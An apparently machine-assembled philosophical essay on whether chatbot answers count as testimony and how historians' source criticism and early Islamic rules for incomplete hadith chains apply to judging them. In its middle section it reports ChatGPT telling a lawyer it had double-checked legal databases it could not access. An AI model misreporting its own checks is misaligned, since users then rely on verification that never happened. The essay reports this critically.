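The second condition excludes a defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction to attach the pads. It also excludes a phone that reads out a text message from the owner's brother, because the message is the brother's testimony. It includes a virtual assistant that used World Health Organization figures to report that 2,414,347,324 doses of Covid vaccine had been given by 21 June 2021, because nobody had thought of that sentence before the assistant produced it.

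Freiman formally defines when a person "obtains knowledge" by AI-testimony. The definition adds only one requirement to the three conditions, that the proposition is true. It doesn't mention reliability, and strictly speaking the person doesn't even have to believe what she reads. Under this definition, if the AI made up what the harbour master ate for breakfast and happened to be right, the visitor would know what he ate. Freiman presumably means to mark off one kind of knowledge and leave the general requirements for knowledge to other theories. But then the visitor can't use the category to determine when she has knowledge.

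The category also doesn't separate reliable sources from unreliable ones. Recorded announcements of train times fall outside it. Elizabeth Fricker calls them "fake testimony", but says that a passenger who finds out the voice is automatic still has the same basis for believing it. The third condition is a matter of degree, and a humanoid robot that speaks in a calm voice meets it better than text on a screen does, even though the voice doesn't make a date of birth the robot gives any more accurate.

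*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a master's thesis from Virginia Tech, objects that inventing new concepts for AI does little to settle the questions people face, such as which system to rely on. It suggests keeping the ordinary concept and reasoning about AIs as if they were human testifiers, much as physicists reason about gas molecules as if they were billiard balls. One attraction of this approach is that people expect such a comparison to fail somewhere, as it does when billiard balls have colours that molecules lack. One difference between the postman and a model is that he might one day remember who told him the date, whereas a model has no such occasion to remember.

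People may already treat chatbots' answers as testimony. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) uses a distinction from the philosophers Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker between an informant, whom one can challenge and hold to standards, and a mere source of information, such as a thermometer. Users argue with chatbots, get annoyed when they are evasive, and accept "You're right, I was mistaken" as a correction, none of which they do with a thermometer. But Petruzella notes that designers build chatbots to apologise and correct themselves, so users' behaviour partly reflects the design. It is poor evidence that the corrections are sound, and Petruzella treats how much belief such statements deserve as a separate question.

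### Gauges and props

The instrument view compares an AI to a thermometer. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, describes several versions of this view before rejecting it. Sanford Goldberg speaks of beliefs formed by relying on an instrument's "read-out", and he thinks that if a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or the way we used the program, never the computer. Ernest Sosa holds that people may trust their senses before they have grounds to think them reliable, because evolution supplied the senses and their reliability together, but that they need a rational basis for trusting an instrument. They get that basis by induction, so the more often the instrument proves right, the better their grounds for relying on it. Sosa even counts language as an instrument, because it gives us access to other people's minds.

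Freiman objects that theories of this kind, which were made for dials and lights, assess whether the device works and whether the user can see it properly, but not the content of its statements. Freiman also objects that they treat the user as if she were alone with the machine. Neither objection seems to defeat these theories, because a person can keep a separate record of the AI's accuracy for each kind of statement and can also use other people's records.

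A better objection starts from Alan Millar's example of a fuel gauge, whose needle points to half because the tank is half full. Only the fuel level moves the needle, so the gauge's past success is a good guide to its next reading. A chatbot is more like a single dial meant to show many different things, only some of which affect it. The harbour master's birth had some influence on the training text, through the register and the local history, but the breakfast had none. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots* (2025), doubts for similar reasons that one can state a percentage of true outputs for chatbots in general. The figure would differ between ChatGPT and Gemini, change when engineers adjusted either of them, and depend on the topic and even the wording of the question. This doesn't refute the instrument view, but it means the visitor needs to know how reliable this chatbot is on questions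 like hers, not just that it is usually right.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, has a different worry, which is that most philosophical theories of meaning imply that a chatbot's outputs don't mean anything. One common premise, which *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* defends, is that words get their meaning partly from a speaker's intentions. Yet people obviously do learn things from chatbots. Mallory's solution is that users engage in make-believe in which the literally meaningless outputs have meaning. He has in mind the kind of make-believe that people use to convey information about a real thing. For example, someone who says a town is on the heel of Italy is pretending that the country is a boot, but her listener can still find the town on a map.

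Mallory thinks that games of make-believe with chatbots can yield knowledge of the world, and that it may sometimes be better to trust a bot than a person. But as Magnus points out, Mallory says explicitly that his account doesn't settle whether anyone ought to believe the output. Quentin Ruyant also treats chatbot outputs as props in a game of make-believe, but only to the extent that the world doesn't train the system directly. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), which reports his argument, adds that the same words can be correct in the game and false about the world. For example, "3 May 1824" can be a correct answer about a man's birth date in a game of local history even if he was born in June.

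### Learning from a source that doesn't know

There is also a more technical reason for doubt. According to the half of the transmission view that Lackey attacks with the case of Stella, nobody can know something solely on the word of a speaker who doesn't know it. Baggio, in *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems* (2025), groups this requirement with similar principles and calls them "counter-closure". Under ordinary closure principles, a person who knows the premises can also know what she deduces from them. Under counter-closure, if she knows a conclusion by deducing it, she must know the premises, and if a hearer knows something solely on a speaker's word, the speaker must know it too. If the requirement about speakers is true, and the chatbot knows nothing, it seems that the visitor can't learn the date from it.

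Baggio first attacks the version for reasoning. A man with a meeting at seven looks at his expensive watch and thinks, "It is exactly 2:58, so I'm not late." It is actually 2:57, but he still knows that he isn't late, although he reasoned from something false. Another person sees a classmate called Nogot driving a Ford, hears him say that he owns it, and concludes that somebody in the class owns a Ford. Nogot doesn't own one, but another classmate, Havit, does, so the conclusion is true by luck and isn't knowledge. Baggio explains the difference by what each person could fall back on. If the man learned that it wasn't exactly 2:58, he could still reason from its being about 2:58. If the second person learned that Nogot didn't own a Ford, he would have no other reason to think that anybody in the class did.

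In discussing testimony, Baggio relies on Stella and a similar case about a teacher who denies climate change, and adds one about an imaginary program called HealthBot-X. Tom has had muscle weakness, pain and spells of paralysis for over five years, and no doctor can explain them. His partner enters his symptoms, scans and history into the program. It suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and recommends an antibody test. The doctors believe the diagnosis because of the output, and eventually confirm it. HealthBot-X has no beliefs, so it can't know anything, but Baggio argues that the doctors learn from it just as Stella's pupils learn from her.

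The medical case is less convincing than the classroom. The program suggested that Tom might have the disorder and named a test that would confirm it or rule it out. Until the doctors had the test result, they had only a promising hypothesis, and once they had it, their belief no longer rested solely on the program. Baggio replies that they gained a basic understanding from the output alone and a fuller one from the test, but a basic understanding of a hypothesis isn't yet knowledge that it is true. Baggio's other example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, is better. It predicts the shapes of proteins, including many that biologists had no practical way of working out. But biologists rely on its predictions because earlier ones matched shapes measured in the laboratory, which is how people come to trust a gauge.

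An opponent can also say that HealthBot-X doesn't testify at all, because nobody can hold it to any standard. Baggio answers by comparing it to a heart. A heart follows no rules and deserves no blame, but we can still ask whether it pumped blood, whether it did so in the normal way, and whether it does so reliably. We can likewise ask whether a medical program gives accurate information and does so consistently.

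The principle covers only beliefs that rest on testimony. If the opponent is right that a chatbot's answer isn't testimony, the principle doesn't require the chatbot to know the date for the visitor to learn it, just as it doesn't require a thermometer to know the temperature. To show that she can't learn the date, someone would have to hold that the chatbot testifies, that it knows nothing, and that every counterexample to the principle fails. But the people most certain that chatbots know nothing usually also deny that they testify. Whether a chatbot knows anything also depends partly on the theory of knowledge. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that chatbots increasingly satisfy theories that require only a reliable process, but not those that require a knower to have reasons she can grasp.

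Baggio sets aside the weaker requirement that somebody at the start of the chain knows, which is roughly what Lackey's critics fall back on. That requirement fits the port example rather well. The curate knew the date he wrote in the register, but nobody at the start of the chain knew about the breakfast.

### Blame and the right to rely

Suppose the visitor has the date carved on a plaque, and it is wrong. She can complain to the postman if hei told her the date, but if she got it from a chatbot, nobody told her. Freiman calls this a problem of "many hands", because engineers, companies and others all contributed to the output and it is unclear who should answer for it. Sparrow and Flenady add that it can be unjust to blame people for claims they never made and could not check. She may still have a grievance against the company about the product in general, for instance if its advertising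 promised more than the chatbot could deliver.

The town council's case is simpler, because the visitor told them the date. By repeating the chatbot's answer as her own claim, she made it her testimony, and she now has to answer for it. She is less able to defend it than the postman, who can at least say that he has lived there for seventy years.

The classification also affects whether she should believe the chatbot by default. Reid thought people may believe one another by default because human beings are disposed to speak the truth, but that reason doesn't cover a chatbot. If its answers count as testimony in Burge's sense, she may accept them unless she has stronger reasons not to. If they are instrument readings, Sosa would want her to have grounds for trusting them first. The classification makes little difference for Hume, who thinks even trust in people needs support from experience.

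She might try to derive the right from the people whose writing went into the training data. Freiman denies that they jointly testify, because none of them intended to tell her anything of the kind. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* similarly argues that a model inherits the products of people's testimony without their standing as speakers. The paper holds that this inheritance supports a claim only where the practice of correcting errors against the facts has shaped the model through data selection and training. It also predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a practice more consistently than the identity of sources or the reasons for doubting them. If so, a model might learn very well how local historians write about harbour officials but lose the one footnote warning that the register for 1824 is unreliable.

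None of this changes how likely the date is to be right. If the chatbot gets nine out of ten such dates right, she should judge the answer by that rate, whether she calls it testimony, a reading or a move in a game. A default right to believe is useful only while she doesn't know the rate, but most people asking about a deputy harbour master don't know it.

### Judging it like a stranger's claim

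Magnus therefore asks what readers can do without one. He thinks chatbots lack the beliefs that knowledge and sincerity require, but his argument doesn't depend on whether their answers are called testimony. For a reader, he says, a chatbot's answer is like a claim on a random website, because she has no relationship with the source and will either believe it or not. He believes an online shop's notice that an item is out of stock, and he wants to know whether he could trust a chatbot even that far. He considers five methods he had earlier listed for judging claims on the internet. He also finds two of them, spot-checks and comparing several sources, unreliable for chatbots. The other three are authority, plausible style and plausible content.

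People often believe a claim because it comes from an established source. Magnus argues that a chatbot could never be one, because it produces "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of speech without any concern for whether it is true. He says that telling it to be careful and truthful only adds more words to the prompt, and that it has a model of how people talk but no model of the world they talk about. He imagines a chess program trained on everything people write about chess, including gossip. Sometimes it would play decently, and sometimes it would make an illegal move or produce an anecdote about Bobby Fischer. Magnus acknowledges an experiment in which a model trained only on records of Othello games developed an internal representation of the board. He replies that a chatbot is also trained on the history of the game and criticism of Shakespeare's play, so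 any representation of the board would be only a small part of its model of how people talk.

His real-life example is from 2023, when a judge fined two lawyers for citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked in legal databases, which it could not access. Some systems can now search before they answer, but when an answer comes from the weights alone, the model has not looked anything up, even if it claims to have checked.

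The premise that a chatbot has no model of the world was doubtful even then. GPT-3.5, which belongs to the same generation as the ChatGPT that Magnus used, could place "City 50337" from distances alone, so text can evidently teach a model something about the world. As for concern for truth, a tide table has none, and sailors rightly treat it as an authority. Magnus could answer that the people who compile the table care whether it is right. The people who build chatbots care too, at least about the answers they can check, but they have almost certainly never checked an answer about the deputy harbour master. So the claim that a chatbot can't be an authority on anything looks too strong, but the visitor still has no reason to treat it as an authority on her question.

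Style is the second clue. Someone who writes like a physicist has probably learned some physics on the way, and so readers take fluency in a subject as a sign of knowledge. Magnus argues that chatbots break this link, since they can sound like experts whether or not they are right. The point doesn't depend on ChatGPT 3.5, nor on his view that chatbots have no model of the world. Write $T$ for the answer's being true, $F$ for its being false and $S$ for its sounding expert. Then

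$$\frac{P(T\mid S)}{P(F\mid S)}=\frac{P(T)}{P(F)}\times\frac{P(S\mid T)}{P(S\mid F)}.$$

With human strangers, the last fraction is usually greater than 1, because people who know a subject sound expert more often than people who don't. If a chatbot sounds equally expert in its true and false answers, the fraction is 1, and the reader can't use style to judge whether an answer is true. If half of such a chatbot's birth dates for minor officials are right, half of the expertly phrased ones are right too. Better models raise the first fraction on the right-hand side, but more polished prose doesn't change the last one.

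The third method is to ask whether the claim is believable. Magnus thinks this works for rejecting answers. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label that appears in only a handful of philosophy papers, including his own. It replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can see that this is wrong without knowing any philosophy. Magnus acknowledges that the example dates from 2023, but the method works on any model that makes such a blunder. It will catch fewer errors as these blunders become rarer, because the remaining errors will sound plausible.

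Using plausibility to accept answers is harder. When little is at stake, it may be reasonable to accept a plausible claim that a person sincerely asserts, because she would normally say if she were guessing. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't distinguish a guess from an assertion, and that its hesitant or confident wording varies independently of its claims. Of his premises, this one has held up least well. Magnus himself reports that ChatGPT 3.5 answered that it had no information about the thesis when he asked about it without any preamble, and Petruzella observes that researchers now treat models' statements of uncertainty as data worth studying and improving. How reliable those statements are has to be measured.

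Another difficulty, which better models don't remove, is that the visitor learns little from finding an answer plausible. A model learns from text what sort of thing people say about nineteenth-century officials, and her sense of what is plausible comes largely from reading the same sort of text. Bread, cold bacon and tea therefore sound right to her for much the same reason that the model produced them. Plausibility doesn't help her check the date either, because 4 June 1823 would sound as right as 3 May 1824.

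## How do historians judge a statement whose origin is unknown?

Historians use "source criticism" to judge what a document or report is worth as evidence. The German historian Leopold von Ranke did much to establish its methods in 1824, when he published a history of the Latin and Germanic peoples with a separate volume examining earlier historians of the period. By the end of the century, professors were writing manuals on these methods. Langlois and Seignobos (1904) wrote one of the best known, *Introduction to the study of history*, for new students at the Sorbonne. It first appeared in French in 1898.

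Langlois and Seignobos divide criticism into two parts. External criticism deals with where a document came from and whether copyists damaged its text. Internal criticism deals with what the author meant, whether he believed it, and whether he was in a position to know. Most internal criticism consists of imagining the author's situation, which is difficult when the author is unknown. Langlois and Seignobos raise this problem themselves, asking, "How are we to criticise an anonymous statement?"

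### Looking for the first observer

Some historians argue that every statement of fact must ultimately rest on somebody's observation. But most statements in most documents are second-hand. Even a general describing his own battle is largely repeating what his officers told him. A historian therefore has to trace a statement back, person by person, to whoever first made it, before asking whether that person was close enough to see, was paying attention, and wrote it down at once. Such a search is conceivable, since some old collections of Arab traditions list the people who passed on each report, but usually the documents don't go back far enough to complete it.

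A statement can be anonymous even in a work whose author is known. Herodotus wrote the *Histories*, but a remark in them about the Scythians is anonymous if nobody knows who told him. In this sense, much of what named historians write is as anonymous as an answer a chatbot gives from its weights.

When historians can't find the origin of a statement, they can still study the people who passed it on. Langlois and Seignobos detect an Athenian and a Delphic bias in the tradition that Herodotus followed, so a story that flatters Athens or the oracle at Delphi deserves extra suspicion. They would also ask what any Greek of the time could have learned about the Scythians, and what prejudices he probably had. The answers suggest in which direction a particular remark is likely to be wrong, but they don't settle whether it is true.

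The historian also needs to know whether the statement travelled in writing or by word of mouth. Writing fixes a statement, whereas each person who repeats it aloud may mix it up with other things they have heard. These changes have many causes, so nobody can measure or reverse them. Since authors seldom admit to relying on hearsay, Langlois and Seignobos ask whether people of that time and place usually wrote down facts of this kind. If they didn't, the statement must have travelled by word of mouth.

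If a statement was passed down in writing and the earlier document is lost, historians can detect the borrowing from its style. A passage whose style clashes with the text around it probably comes from an older document. The more closely the author copied it the better, because he can't have added any reliable information that his source lacked.

### Why legend cannot be sifted

Legends, the most striking product of word of mouth, may contain some truth, but Langlois and Seignobos think nothing in a legend shows which parts are true. They therefore consider it hopeless to look for the truth by removing what seems to have been added. Eighteenth-century rationalists tried this when they cut the miracles out of Bible stories and kept the rest as history. Langlois and Seignobos compare this to cutting Puss in Boots out of the fairy tale and keeping the Marquis of Carabas, whom the cat makes up,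 as a historical character. They also reject the subtler method of comparing several legends to find a common core. They treat a legend as evidence of what a people imagined, and would even discard the opening chapters of Thucydides because he built them on legend.

Rejecting a legend because its origin is unknown is severe, since archaeological finds or inscriptions might confirm part of it. But the historian would then be relying on that evidence rather than on the legend.

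A reader who rejects a chatbot's absurd claims and believes the rest makes the rationalists' mistake. For the same reason, Magnus thought that plausibility was a better guide for rejecting a chatbot's answers than for accepting them. A contributor to *On the Merits of ChatGPT and the like as Historian's Assistants*, a discussion on a mailing list for historians of computing, went further. The contributor thought that the mixture of invention and apparent good sense "casts a veil of fabulism over all the output", and that a model that is right more often might therefore be less trustworthy. Taken literally, that is hard to accept, because someone who believes all of a model's answers is better off with a model that makes fewer mistakes. But people are less inclined to check a model's answers when its mistakes are rarer.

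Treating all AI output as legend would also go too far. Models learn from written text, much of it sober and accurate, and researchers can measure how often a model is right by asking it questions they already know the answers to, which they can't do with the tellers of a Greek myth.

The comparison fits best where the training text was sparse. *The Origins and Veracity of References 'Cited' by Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Spennemann, 2025) describes an article on the archaeology of Guam that ChatGPT 3.5 attributed to "Best, S., & Clark, G." in 2023. The reference combined real researchers' names with fragments of real titles, but the article didn't exist. A reader who knew nothing about the subject could not have told that these real pieces formed an invented reference.

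### Facts that are hard to get wrong

History can still make use of anonymous statements, because many of the facts it needs are coarse. A chemist needs exact measurements, while a historian may only need to know that a town existed or that a custom was common. Langlois and Seignobos list three kinds of fact that are probably right even if nobody knows who reported them:

1. Facts that the author had no reason to lie about, or could not have lied about successfully. He may have admitted something that damaged his own side, or said something that everyone at the time could check. He may also have mentioned it only as background.
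2. Facts so large that it was hard to be mistaken about them, such as a war, or a monument that stood for many years.
3. Facts that the author would not have reported unless they were true, because he found them incredible or did not understand them. One example is the answers Joan of Arc gave at her trial, some of which went over the heads of the people recording them.

Judging the first and third kinds requires some knowledge of the author's world. Charles IX of France declared himself responsible for the massacre of Protestants on St Bartholomew's Day, which looks like a damaging confession, but Langlois and Seignobos think it was a false boast. A writer who believes in monsters doesn't find them incredible, so the strangeness of his report of one doesn't make it more credible.

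Huge numbers of people saw the Berlin Wall fall or felt the effects, and many of them wrote about it at the time. A statement that such a large event happened is unlikely to be wrong, whoever makes it, so the same reasoning works for a chatbot much as it does for a person.

It needs one change, however. Langlois and Seignobos count the mere existence of a man or a city among the facts that are hard to get wrong, presumably because human authors seldom invent either by accident, but models do invent things by accident. Over half the references that ChatGPT 3.5 gave Spennemann in 2023 were to works that did not exist. When he repeated the exercise in 2025, the figure was 10% for ChatGPT-4o and 7% for DeepSeek R1. These models are old now, and the rate was clearly falling, but it still wasn't safe to assume that a cited book existed. With a model, many people must have written about a fact as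 well as observed it. Half the port may have seen the deputy harbour master every morning, but if only two documents mention him, a model could get even his existence wrong.

People also write a great deal about things that nobody observed. In *Generative AI and historical authority*, published by the National Council on Public History, a historian asks ChatGPT about a line on a candle and the darkness that internet memes attribute to Anne Frank. The chatbot alternated between attributing it to Frank and to another writer, Anne Hillman. Langlois and Seignobos give a much older example, the words that tradition attributes to Luther at the Diet of Worms, which historians know he didn't say. A spoken sentence is a small, brief event, and ten thousand copies of a meme don't add anyone who heard it. What matters is how many people were in a position to observe the event, and training, which roughly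 preserves the effect of repetition, doesn't account for that.

### The breakfast

Langlois and Seignobos don't think criticism can prove any fact. It can only label statements as more or less probable, unless the author can have had no information about what he states. Such a statement is "null and void", and the historian should reject it as he would a forged document.

Nobody wrote down what the deputy harbour master ate for breakfast that Tuesday, so nothing in the training text can have told the model. The visitor can conclude this without knowing anything about the model's honesty or general accuracy. Langlois and Seignobos warn that precise details give a story a false appearance of truth, so the detail that the bacon was cold shouldn't persuade her. They also describe people who fill in official forms about matters they haven't looked into, and reporters who write about a ceremony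 from the printed programme without attending it. A model that answers the question about breakfast is doing something similar, because it fills a gap with a typical answer.

A "void" statement may still be true, and the man may well have eaten bacon. Langlois and Seignobos point out that if a poet mentions golden gates, a historian can infer that gates and gold existed, but not that anyone ever had a golden gate. In the same way, bread, bacon and tea all existed, but the meal may not have happened.

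The visitor can't read every diary in the county, so it is hard for her to know that nobody recorded the fact. She can borrow the test for word of mouth and ask whether people usually wrote such things down. Clergymen recorded births and baptisms as part of their job, but hardly anyone recorded what a minor official had for breakfast. Other cases are easier, because a model that hasn't searched for anything can't have any information about an event after its training ended or a conversation that nobody recorded. If a diary that mentions his breakfasts does turn up, the answer is no longer void and becomes like any other thinly documented claim.

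### The birth date

The date of birth has some value as evidence, because the curate wrote it down and a model may have trained on a text that copied it. But the evidence is limited, because a birth happens once, in one room, and a day and a year are the kind of detail copyists get wrong.

When a fact rests on one document, Langlois and Seignobos tell historians to attribute it, as in "Thucydides states", rather than assert it themselves, just as scientists do with an isolated observation. They complain that historians ignore this rule, with the absurd result that the least documented facts seem the most certain. Hardly anyone argues about the wars of the Medes, which only Herodotus describes, but people keep arguing about the French Revolution because hundreds of contemporaries described it and contradicted one another. The visitor could be misled in the same way. She may search for an hour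 and find nothing that contradicts 3 May 1824 because almost nobody has written about the man.

The rule is strict, and Langlois and Seignobos themselves relax it for simple, obvious facts, such as the Gallic institutions Caesar describes. It also limits only what historians may assert as established, so they can still call a single statement probable. The visitor could therefore tentatively believe the date if she had reason to think the chatbot was good at such dates, but she would be wrong to carve it on a plaque as fact.

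Writing "according to a chatbot" under the statement would be honest but not very useful, because the chatbot may give a different date tomorrow, whereas anyone can open Thucydides and find the same sentence in the same place. In *Artificial intelligence and history* (2026), an interview published by Luxembourg's Centre for Contemporary and Digital History (C²DH), the historian Finola Finn says her profession needs standard ways of documenting how it uses AI. A record of an answer like this one would need at least the model, the exact question and the day it was asked.

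Historians do better to look for facts that fit together. Langlois and Seignobos accept that several poorly proved facts can strengthen one another. For example, the dates and places in a king's itinerary do so if he could have made the journey they describe. If a census taken in March 1851 gave the deputy harbour master's age as 26, that would fit a birth on 3 May 1824. It would fit a birth in June 1824 equally well, so it would support the year more than the day.

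### Motives and seams

A large part of the manual is about lying. Langlois and Seignobos list six reasons an author might lie, including personal advantage, vanity, hatred of the other side and the wish to tell a better story. When a person states an indifferent fact, one he has no reason to falsify, such as the birth date of a dead official, he most likely read it or heard it somewhere. A chatbot has no reason to falsify the date either, but that is little help to the visitor in judging it, because a model may produce a date whether or not its training text contained one.

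Motives still matter when the people behind a model have them. In *Using Generative AI in Historical Practice*, Fox mentions that DeepSeek R1 refused to discuss the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square, and that one of Google's early image generators produced racially diverse German soldiers of the Second World War. The second case resembles one of the faults the manual lists, adjusting the facts to suit the public's sensibilities. A historian can reasonably ask what a developer, or the people who wrote the training text, wanted readers to think about Tiananmen Square, but none of them probably had a motive to mislead readers about the harbour master.

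Historians' reasoning about the third kind of reliable fact also applies poorly to AI models. If a sober witness reports something he finds incredible, he probably saw it, because he had no other reason to say it. But a model's strange statement can simply be a bad guess. For example, the oddity of ChatGPT 3.5's answer about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis was not evidence that the answer was true.

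The greatest loss with AI is the change in style that can reveal copied text. A medieval chronicler who copied an older text often left it looking different from his own prose. A model will normally put a parish register, a local history and its own guess into the same smooth paragraph, so the visitor can't see where the register stops and the guess begins. OER Project (2026) describes AI as severing language from its context and recombining the pieces into something plausible. If the chatbot wrote "the third day of May in the year of our Lord 1824", she might suspect that it was reproducing an old document, but models are also very good at imitating them.

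It is hard to say whether a language model passes things on in writing or by word of mouth, because it learns from written text but doesn't generally keep the text as a copyist would. Spennemann gave four models sentences from three books on archaeology and related subjects, each with a name or other key word removed, and asked them to fill in the missing word. They were right between 24% and 43% of the time, but they could sometimes have worked out the answer without remembering the text. For example, "Glock" was the word missing from a sentence about people in Australia shooting at beer cans with police-issue pistols.

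Spennemann concludes that the models' knowledge of such books comes mainly from sources like Wikipedia. The test doesn't quite establish that, since a person who had read all three books would probably fail it too. But it suggests that the models had not preserved the books' wording, and in this respect they are more like the postman than a shelf of copies.

### What historians do with AI text

The search for a tradition's bias is easier to apply to AI. In the C²DH interview, Finn and her colleague Frédéric Clavert note that most AI is centred on the West and that minority languages are poorly represented. Historians can use that bias to judge an answer they can't trace, much as they use the Athenian bias in Herodotus. If the port's records were in a minority language, the visitor would have more reason to doubt the date.

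Some biases come from reading old texts with present-day meanings in mind. *HistoRAG* (Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann, 2026) describes a system for studying 102,189 articles published in the German magazine *Der Spiegel* between 1950 and 1979. When language models summarised readers' letters about automation, they consistently took "Rationalisierung" to mean automation or the loss of jobs to machines. They missed that the word also reminded readers in the 1950s of the movement to rationalise industry in the Weimar Republic.

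The wording of a search caused another distortion. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann searched the archive with computing terms from the 1970s and looked at the 50 closest passages. None came from the 1950s, when a common term was "Elektronenhirn", or electronic brain. Their remedy was to divide the thirty years into shorter periods and retrieve the same number of passages from each. The fault was in retrieval rather than in an answer from the model's weights, but Langlois and Seignobos saw the same danger in questioning witnesses. They argue that every question suggests at least the form of its answer, and that the person asking usually doesn't know the facts.

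Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann call the text that models write from these sources *Zwischentexte*, or intermediate texts, and treat it as a set of proposals for a historian to check. Several summaries opened with a story from 1955 about factories without people, which included a raised glass. Langlois and Seignobos would have been suspicious of the glass, and so were Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann, but they found it in the source. The summaries also claimed that the public mood changed in 1964, and cited a letter saying that the magazine was practically creating panic. The quotation was accurate, but the full letter was partly about the magazine's inconsistency. Its writer complained that an editorial spread panic while an interview in the magazine played the danger down. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann regard the change in 1964 as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

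These checks were possible because the system linked its claims to the letters. When a model answers from its weights, the historian has to find the document first. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann acknowledge that they haven't yet tested whether their method helps practising historians.

Teachers have adapted source criticism more directly. The Critical AI Literacy Team's *Understanding AI as a Historical Source* (2024) gives students questions about the provenance, authority, accuracy, bias and purpose of an AI's answer. One question is what training data the model used to produce it, which students normally cannot find out. In a more practical exercise, students ask a chatbot for obscure details they can verify, such as the dates of minor battles, and compare the answers with the records. Such checks are still necessary, although *From enthusiasm to disappointment and back again* (2026), from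 the history institute of the Polish Academy of Sciences (IH PAN), considers invented answers a smaller problem than they were three years earlier.

All these methods treat the AI's answer as a claim that may be true or false. The French historian Marc Bloch, a founder of the Annales school, thought historians relied too much on what people had deliberately recorded. His *Apologie pour l'histoire ou Métier d'historien*, written during the Second World War, uses Langlois and Seignobos's manual as a foil, though he also pays tribute to both men. According to *Marc Bloch's philosophy of history* (2020), he doubted that contemporary documents and narratives deserved their privileged position, and he also pointed to ruins, inscriptions and place names. A place name can show who once lived somewhere, even though nobody chose it to inform historians.

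A historian can also use a chatbot's answer as evidence of the writing that produced it. Clavert studies AI as a maker of primary sources and uses chatbots to investigate collective memory. Werner, in *AI's Personas and Historical Knowledge*, put the same five textbook questions to four AI set-ups and compared their accounts of history. Such research has an advantage over the study of old chronicles, because a historian can run a model again under different conditions but can only imagine the conditions under which a chronicler wrote. The bread, cold bacon and tea are good evidence of how people now picture a Victorian breakfast, just as a legend is evidence of what a people imagined.

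But the historian has to know that a chatbot wrote the answer. Clavert expects that in twenty years it will be hard to tell which parts of today's sources are artificial, and he doesn't know whether small changes to the old methods will be enough. If the town council puts 3 May 1824 on its website, a later historian may be unable to tell whether the date came from the parish register or from a chatbot.

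## When have scholars and courts accepted reports that leave out the source?

A historian who can't trace a statement may call it probable and leave it there, but a jurist ruling on whether a man's prayer was valid must accept or reject the report. So must a judge when the police request a search warrant because of an anonymous letter. Early Muslim scholars and twentieth-century American judges both wrote rules for reports that don't name their source.

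### The missing link in a hadith

A hadith is a short report of something the Prophet Muhammad said or did. Most Muslims treat these reports as a source of religious law alongside the Qurʾan. Each normally opens with its isnād, the chain of people who passed it on. *The Epistle on Legal Theory* (2015), a modern translation of a treatise by the jurist al-Shāfiʿī, who died in 820, contains many examples. In one, al-Shāfiʿī heard from Mālik, who heard from ʿAbdallāh ibn Dīnār, who heard from Ibn ʿUmar, that people in Qubāʾ were at morning prayer, facing Syria, when a man brought news of a new revelation and they turned to face the Kaaba in Mecca. Ibn ʿUmar was a Companion, someone who had known the Prophet, and Ibn Dīnār was a Successor, someone who had learned from the Companions. A critic can check whether each man in the chain was honest, had a good memory and could have met the man before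 him.

In a mursal report, a Successor tells what the Prophet said or did without saying who told him. *The Stance of al-Imām al-Shāfi'ī* (Mohd Hussain, Al Shami and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to an Arabic verb for letting something go, as if the narrator had left the chain of narrators loose instead of tying it to a known person. It also mentions a derivation from a word for moving fast, in which the narrator hurried and dropped part of the chain.

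Al-Shāfiʿī was willing to rely on one person's word. He points out that the worshippers in Qubāʾ changed the direction of their prayer because of one man they considered truthful. He objected to mursal reports because nobody can examine the person missing from them. That person might be a Companion, but he might also be another Successor, or somebody whose reports critics would reject if they knew his name.

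This happened even to Ibn Shihāb, of whom al-Shāfiʿī says that no transmitter he knows of names better sources. Ibn Shihāb related that the Prophet told a man who laughed during prayer to wash and pray again. When a transmitter called Maʿmar asked him where he got this, he named Sulaymān ibn Arqam, a younger man of much lower standing. Sulaymān had the story from al-Ḥasan of Basra, who was born after the Prophet died and so must have heard it from somebody else again. Al-Shāfiʿī rejected the report and concluded that if Ibn Shihāb could do this, nobody was safe from it. (He begins his own account of the affair with "A trustworthy person reported to us", and doesn't name the person.)

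### Al-Shāfiʿī's conditions

Many jurists used mursal reports anyway. Joseph Schacht writes in *Origins of Muhammadan Jurisprudence* (1950) that Mālik, namesake of the Mālikī school, relied on them but ignored those that disagreed with his doctrine, even when he had transmitted them himself. The Iraqi jurists, whose tradition became the Ḥanafī school, did not consider mursal reports well authenticated, but still let them override reports with a full chain.

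The Iraqis had one good argument. Ibrāhīm al-Nakhaʿī explained that when he quoted the Companion Ibn Masʿūd without naming a source, more than one of Ibn Masʿūd's associates had told him the report. He named his source when he had only one. Most people do something similar, since hardly anyone cites a source for the fall of the Berlin Wall. But a listener can infer from a missing name that there were several sources only if he knows the speaker's habits.

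Schacht thought that mursal reports were generally older than reports with full chains, because jurists had looked for early authorities to support existing doctrine. Later historians have disputed much of his argument. If he was right, an incomplete chain could be more accurate than a complete one, just as giving no reference is better than inventing one.

Al-Shāfiʿī took a middle position. He was willing to consider mursal reports only from the oldest Successors, who had often met Companions, and he looked at each man's habits. When the narrator does name his sources, they should be known and acceptable people. When he relates the same thing as someone with a good memory, he should not contradict him, and if his version differs at all, it should be less complete. Al-Shāfiʿī also wanted support from elsewhere, which could take any of four forms:

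1. Reliable narrators transmit something to the same effect with a complete chain.
2. Another incomplete report agrees with it, from a narrator who learned from different people.
3. A Companion held an opinion that agrees with it.
4. Most scholars give rulings to the same effect.

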